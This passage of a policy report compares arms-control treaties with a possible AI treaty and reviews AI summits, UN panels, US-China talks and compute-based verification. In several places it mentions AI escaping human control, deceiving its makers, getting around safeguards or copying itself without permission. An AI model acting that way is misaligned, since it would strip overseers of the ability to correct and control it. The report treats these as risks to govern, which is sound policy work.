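| Test | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Baruch Plan | Biological Weapons Convention |
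|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Main producers at first, now every state | Nearly all states, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Every state, on paper | Nearly all states |
| Binding force | Yes | Yes, but five states may keep their weapons | Yes, on paper | Yes |
| Verification | States' own reports, checked against the atmosphere | Inspections of nuclear material | International control of mines and plants, with inspections | None |
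| Enforcement | Ban on trade with non-members | UN Security Council, with vetoes | Penalties that no state could veto | UN Security Council, with vetoes |
| Speed | 1983 to 1989 | 1958 to 1970 | Proposed in 1946, never adopted | 1968 to 1975 |
| Durability | Members have tightened it repeatedly | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | None | Still in force, after a huge violation |

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these treaties. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nordic governments proposed international controls in 1983, and the Protocol took effect in 1989. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified it at first,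 but they included all the major producers.

Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers and made staying out more costly. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a common fund to pay for the change. Chemical companies lost less than they had feared because they could sell the substitutes. Without a world government, these conditions together turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game.

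The first version of the Montreal Protocol would only have halved CFC use in rich countries. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits its later success partly to a design that let members tighten the limits as three expert panels reported new evidence. Members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical without a new ratification, but adding a new group of chemicals takes far longer. According to EIA's *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases, in 2009. Members agreed in 2016, and the amendment took effect in January 2019, ten years after the proposal, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state around the middle of this century, according to a UN assessment described in ECO Magazine's *Montreal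 Protocol Emerges as a Powerful Climate Treaty*.

The Baruch Plan was much more ambitious. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

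The Baruch Plan would have done best of the four on coverage, verification and enforcement, and it is the only one that states never adopted. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Their argument fits the Baruch Plan well, because inspectors free to go anywhere in the Soviet Union in 1946 would have revealed a weak country's defences as well as its secret bomb project.

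States later settled for the more modest goal of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland proposed such limits in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promise not to acquire any and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but far fewer ever got them. The treaty probably helped, but so did American security guarantees and the high cost of building a bomb.

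Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared, and inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then sought wider powers, but states have to accept these separately. When the IAEA does find a breach, it can report it to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers can block action.

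Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and the convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheating and still expose commercial and defence secrets, which is the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe.

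International agreement has not become easier to reach. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) argues that states could make DNA suppliers screen their orders without a new treaty, by clarifying that existing rules require it. But it says even this clarification would probably be difficult to agree on in today's politics.

### What AI has in common with these cases

AI most resembles CFCs in that a few companies make the most advanced products. The governments of a few countries could bind nearly all of today's leading developers, much as the first members of the Montreal Protocol covered the main producers. States also began to regulate CFCs before scientists had settled how much damage the chemicals did, so disagreement about the danger of AI need not rule out a treaty.

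The economics are much less favourable for AI than they were for CFCs. CFCs were a small part of the business of DuPont, their largest maker, and DuPont could sell the replacements. Advanced models are the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and no safe substitute does everything customers and governments want from them. A narrower system could replace a frontier model for some jobs, such as reading medical scans, but probably not for the general work that makes frontier models so valuable.

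Cheating on an AI treaty would also be harder to detect than cheating on the CFC ban. CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, so scientists were able to report an unexplained rise in emissions of one CFC in 2018 and later trace much of it to eastern China. A training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Like a nuclear weapons programme, it does need scarce equipment, in the form of large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could count. But software is easy to copy and one data centre can serve many purposes, and in these respects AI is closer to biological weapons.

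The most important difference may be how many violations and exemptions each problem can tolerate. The ozone layer survived years of smuggling and late compliance because the damage depended on the total amount of gas released. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could let five countries keep their bombs because a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it. If an AI could escape its makers' control, a treaty that exempted the leading countries would not cover the most dangerous projects. An AI treaty would therefore have to bind the strongest states more tightly than the nuclear treaty does, and those states are the best able to refuse.

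### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The current talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human control, are the closest test of treaty-making for AI. States began discussing these weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to draw up the elements of a possible agreement by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026.

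Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting formal negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists say that in a few places armies have already used drones that can strike on their own.

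These talks are a discouraging but inexact precedent. Autonomous weapons give an army an advantage without obviously threatening the country that owns them, whereas an AI that could escape control would threaten its owner too. A government that believed this would have more reason to agree to a treaty on AI than to one on autonomous weapons.

Countries that want rules can leave a forum where everyone has a veto, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1996. Their treaty took effect in March 1999, less than two and a half years after Canada launched the process, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it because they fear Russia. A similar treaty would be fast enough to matter for AI, but it would do little about a risk that comes mainly from developers in the United States and China.

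### The choice of precedents

Citing the Montreal Protocol or the Baruch Plan can make an AI treaty look likely or hopeless. All these cases are famous because they went unusually well or badly, so they can't show how often such efforts succeed. The Alva Myrdal Centre's database has a similar limitation. Its 128 entries are all agreements that states managed to write down, so it leaves out the many dangerous technologies that never got that far.

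States also tend to agree to things that require little of them. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the 1972 convention required the United States to give up almost nothing. Good compliance with an easy treaty is weak evidence of how states would treat a demanding one. But governments often turn to treaties for problems that other measures have failed to solve, which could make treaties look less effective than they are.

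Average durations are also biased because they include only treaties that took effect. They leave out the Baruch Plan and the autonomous weapons talks, which never produced a treaty. Estimates based on these averages are therefore too optimistic about a new proposal, unless it has some special advantage.

A shock can help states agree on a treaty quickly. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states wrote a convention on reporting nuclear accidents and brought it into force by that October. But it only requires them to warn each other, not to give up reactors or let inspectors into them.

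### How much time a treaty would have

If a government formally proposed an AI treaty at the end of 2026, it would take effect in late 2032 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, or in 2038 at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The autonomous weapons talks will have taken 15 years to produce even a draft if they meet their deadline. At that pace, a draft AI treaty would be ready in 2041.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or even 2027. He reasons that AI research, like the mathematics where AI has advanced so quickly, consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable answers. On this forecast, all three treaties in the table that took effect would have taken too long. Paul Christiano, who in 2022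 preferred ordinary policy work to a single developer's act, now thinks there is even less time. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he doubts that better AI researchers could speed up progress enormously without much more computing power and data. By 2040, a treaty at Montreal's pace would have been in force for seven years, and one at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for about two. But Erdil also gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of an explosive acceleration within three years, so even his forecast includes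 a considerable risk that a treaty would come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of such an acceleration above 50 percent.

Past forecasts give some reason to take the shorter dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

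But the boldest forecasts were too fast. Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, that transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, although they expected other constraints to slow it further. Both exercises scored progress over a year or two, and neither settles whether Patel or Erdil is right about the final steps.

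A treaty can also take effect years before its restrictions apply in full. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most uses in 1996, 13 years after the Nordic proposal, and developing countries did so in 2010, 27 years after it. On the same schedule, an AI treaty would fully bind rich countries in about 2039, just before Erdil's median date, and all other countries in about 2053.

All of these forecasts depend on policy, though. Christiano's odds, for instance, apply only if nobody slows development down. If the leading states first agreed on a simple delay of about three years, a treaty at Montreal's pace could take effect before the capabilities that Patel expects by 2030 arrive. In 2022 both camps would have asked what the delay was for, and here its purpose would be to allow time for the treaty.

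## Summits, declarations and United Nations bodies

Since 2023, governments have discussed advanced AI at a series of summits and in two new United Nations bodies. Nearly all of the resulting agreements are voluntary. Governments could still use them to prepare for a treaty, by accepting that the danger is real and deciding which models are too dangerous to build.

### The four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named loss of control as one source of it.

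The Bletchley Declaration required very little of its signers. They "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. Each country could classify risks and write policies in its own way. The countries kept their two most concrete promises, to meet again in 2024 and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, and did not include China. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

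Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a more specific statement in Seoul the following day. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but are not listed on this one, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The statement, published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two severe risks. A model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

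The ministers planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, with the "ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this a commitment by 27 nations, which is stronger than the wording the ministers signed. It was still the closest the summits came to starting a pivotal process, because any rule against dangerous models has to define which models are dangerous. Companies separately promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds.

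The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 contains neither the governments' thresholds nor any proposals for them (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Officials may have worked on them privately, but the published statement only commends the earlier summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. It does not mention catastrophic harm. The only risk its signatories specifically promise to keep addressing is AI's effect on the integrity of information. Its main initiatives concern public-interest AI, energy and jobs.

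Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the declaration at the Paris summit, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain had refused. The British government said the text was too unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against heavy regulation.

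The signers took on no legal duties. EU member states approved the statement four days before the summit opened, and the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) labels it an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. A note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) adds that the scope was limited to civil uses of AI, as at the previous summits, which would have excluded an army's own AI project from the discussion.

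The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced the declaration with the most endorsers, but it also had the least substance. The copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times. Its section on security recommends voluntary measures led by industry, and elsewhere the endorsers mostly "take note of" platforms and guidelines for spreading AI more widely. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

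Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Safety is back on the agenda, but "safe use" concerns how people use AI, and much of the danger this report considers comes from building it. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to prepare the meeting. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

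The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi.

### Reports by independent experts

The most substantial product of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit and the first full edition before the Paris summit. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

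PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the report's findings would inform the discussions in New Delhi. They may have done so, but they had little chance of changing the declaration, because the report came out on 3 February and the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, was already almost identical to the final text.

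The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI. Member states agreed to the idea in September 2024 and settled the details in August 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution also set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military AI. The panel has 40 members, and its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

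The resolution passed by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States forced a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States could not block the decision, as it could in the talks on autonomous weapons, but the decision only appointed experts to write reports.

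The panel published its first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and a comprehensive report is due in 2027. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said in a United Nations statement (2026) that scientists cannot yet rule out a catastrophe from more capable AI, whether people misuse it or it acts by itself. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

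Two of the panel's figures are relevant to whether a distributed process could work. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent, so an agreement between those two countries would cover far more of the danger than one among all the others. The size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks they can handle at the time of the Geneva summit will be five to 16 times as large as at the New Delhi summit 16 months earlier.

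### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table for the first time, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

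The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. China had already urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

Delegates discussed safety in a session of nearly three hours on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", transcribed in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The European Union's statement to the meeting, the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, mentions recent developments in frontier AI and the need for countries to share information about them quickly.

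The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. Catastrophic risk is not one of the four. Civil society groups had asked the chairs to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

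The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly has not authorised any later Dialogues, although the panel's members serve until February 2029. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. Tanner and colleagues also describe each power building its own group. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 parties have signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

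### A treaty and a code of conduct

One of these international texts is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it.

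The convention requires its parties to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a ban. Its exemptions cover much of what matters for catastrophic risk. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It mostly does not apply to research and development before a system is available for use. Each government can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address their risks in some other way.

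The research exemption is the most serious of these for anyone worried about loss of control, because a model could escape or deceive its makers during training or testing, before its public release. The convention does cover testing that could interfere with human rights. A government could interpret that clause broadly enough to include dangerous experiments, but it doesn't have to.

The Hiroshima process is closer to the subject, though it is voluntary. The G7, a group of seven large democracies that does not include China, began it in 2023 and published a code of conduct for advanced AI two days before the Bletchley summit. The code lists dangers that developers should look for, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects companies' voluntary reports on their own compliance. Officials updated the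 reporting system in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted at their June summit do not mention the process.

### How the texts score

| Text or body | Coverage | Binding force | Verification | Enforcement | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | None | None | None | Quick to agree, but sets no rules | Paris text dropped catastrophic harm |
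| Seoul ministers | 27 countries and the EU, without China | None | None | None | Thresholds planned within nine months | Paris text dropped the thresholds |
| Paris | 58 countries and two unions, without the US and UK | None | None | None | Sets no rules on dangerous models | Summits continue |
| New Delhi | 87 countries at first, with the US and China | None | None | None | Sets no rules on dangerous models | Too recent to judge |
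| Council of Europe convention | Mostly Europe and its partners, without China | Yes, after ratification | Parties' own reports | No international penalties | Opened in 2024 after about two years of talks | Parties may withdraw |
| Hiroshima process | Companies that volunteer | None | Companies' own reports | None | Code ready within months | Updated in 2026, then absent from leaders' texts |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to every UN member | None | None | None | Nearly two years from decision to first meeting | Panel until 2029, one more Dialogue |

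These efforts do best on coverage and badly on almost everything else. None could end the danger even if every signer kept its promises, because none requires a developer to stop building anything. They may lower the risk a little by giving officials common evidence and regular contact with each other. Critch's proposal depends on influential outsiders understanding the danger before the last minute, and the expert reports could help them do so.

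### Diluted or widened

Governments wrote about catastrophic harm at Bletchley and severe risks in Seoul, but by New Delhi they had stopped using the word "risk". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as having "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development. One explanation is that governments replaced safety with investment as their priority. The AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India. Nolan's Fortune report (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also has a "$200 billion boost" in its headline.

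The other explanation is that more countries joined, and the text had to suit them all. A country without a frontier developer or enough computing power has good reason to ask for access first. The Bletchley Declaration had already mentioned the digital divide, and the Seoul leaders had already put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

The lists of signers suggest that declarations don't simply lose content as they gain members. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and China all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries described models evading human oversight, and 25 of those countries are on the embassy's list of endorsers for New Delhi. Those 25 could have repeated the warning in a separate statement, as a smaller group did on testing at Bletchley. The UN panel has members from every region and the backing of 117 countries, and its chair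 still warns of catastrophic harm.

Pressure against safety came from the United States as well as from poorer countries. The United States had a new administration by the time of the Paris summit. In February 2026 it voted against a panel of scientists and then endorsed a declaration that placed no obligations on it. This suggests that its willingness to sign a text depended on the content as well as on the number of countries involved.

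Both explanations are probably partly right, but four summits are too few to show how much each one matters, because the hosts, the members and the American government changed over the same period. The texts show what governments were willing to sign, but not why. A government may also leave a danger out of a declaration because it prefers to deal with it elsewhere. The February draft shows that the New Delhi wording was settled before the leaders arrived. Only earlier drafts and records of the negotiations could show whether anyone had proposed a passage on risk and, if so, who removed it.

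The texts are even weaker evidence of effect. Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes in the same month as the Bletchley summit, but they might have done so without it. A vague declaration can also do some good, since Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties seemed to have more effect at signing than when they became law. Finding out whether the summits changed anything requires looking at what companies and government agencies did afterwards.

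## Talks between the United States and China, and how a deal could be verified

Because the United States and China dominate AI computing, a deal between them could cover most frontier development. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in 2024, then did not return to the subject until 2026. By November 2026 they had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit what their companies build.

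### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, who wanted to discuss technical risks and complained about China's misuse of AI. A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side, which objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Chips were a large part of the dispute for China, but the Americans wanted to discuss safety separately. The governments issued separate accounts of the meeting and held no second round before President Biden left office.

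Biden and Xi Jinping did agree on one point when they met in Lima that November, affirming that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either country, since neither was known to want AI to make that decision and neither offered the other a way to check. Still, later negotiators could build on it. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed official talks on all military uses of AI, and a summit between Xi and President Trump with AI at the top of the agenda.

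In 2025 the two governments were mostly occupied with tariffs, and the deal Trump and Xi reached in South Korea that October covered trade, rare earths and fentanyl. AI safety returned to the agenda at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the new government dialogue on AI among the summit's most important results, but notes that only China announced it as a formal outcome. The United States at first issued no matching statement.

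The dialogue then became part of the trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue talking about AI safety and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This arrangement brings in officials senior enough to make a deal, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks, much as the chip dispute hindered the talks in Geneva.

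Just before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump expected no new guardrails and said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The White House nevertheless announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would also meet by November. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In May, by contrast, only Beijing had announced a result.

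The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The dialogue's name therefore doesn't show that either government plans to negotiate about systems far beyond human ability.

### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and set up the alert channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

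Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for more coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Officials may have held one separately to meet the November deadline. The leaders' meeting produced general statements but no published rule.

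Trump said he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In an interview reported by BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said they "didn't get into the definition". The only text the two leaders released with Vladimir Putin that day, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

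Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that AI should not start major military operations without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it rests on one official's account in a television interview, and "involved" could mean anything from weighing the decision to pressing a button.

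| Subject | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both leaders affirmed it in 2024 |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent announced it after Shenzhen |
| AI dialogue | One session in September, by China's account; unclear whether the November session took place |
| Incident channel | The White House announced it; no public rules on its use |
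| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent expected it |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump reported agreement in principle, without a definition |
| Limits on training, with inspections | Only outside researchers have proposed them |

Neither government has presented any of these as a signed agreement. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

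### Whether Chinese officials fear the same danger

The race is an assurance game only if both governments believe in the danger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay counts against the claim, often made by Americans who oppose restraint, that China doesn't believe in the danger. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

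The Party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay shows at least that the fear is acceptable at a high level, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. A country that is behind in a race gains when the country ahead slows down, so China would have a reason to publish such warnings even if its leaders did not believe them. It would be better evidence of real concern if China accepted inspections that put it at a disadvantage.

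Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Judging by the public record, doubt about the danger is now a bigger obstacle in Washington than in Beijing.

### Turning a promise into a number

If both governments did want limits, each would need to know whether the other was keeping them. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that examines how to turn a goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check.

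A pledge not to use more than 10^24 operations to train a model is much easier to verify than a pledge not to build a superintelligence, because nobody can measure how close a project is to superintelligence. The number of operations is roughly the number of chips, times each chip's top speed, times the share of that speed it achieves in practice, times the seconds it runs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days, and ten thousand would take three. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how long they ran on one model, can check whether the site kept to the limit.

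But a count of operations measures danger only indirectly, because better algorithms make each operation more productive and developers can improve a finished model by other means. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking chips whose owners distrust each other, gives examples of other rules that countries might want to verify, such as requiring models to keep their written reasoning readable to human monitors. Inspectors checking that rule would need to know how the model works, which is more sensitive information than its size.

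Next, inspectors have to find the chips. Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so countries could register each chip at the factory and track it to the data centre. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that large data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require owners to hand over usage logs. Chips sold before the register began would be harder to find because somebody would have to trace them one by one.

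### Checking what the chips are doing

Satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims about how chips are being used: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that some methods are more mature than others and that arrangements acceptable to both countries need more research and testing.

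Oversight relies mainly on people, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who report violations. Some of this already works. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that the European Union, the United States and China already have audits or reporting duties of some kind, but warns that self-reporting by developers can't replace outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a scale of assurance levels and recommends the first for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These audits assume that the developer broadly cooperates. An inspector from a rival state would need methods that work even when the host is trying to deceive them, and these are much less developed.

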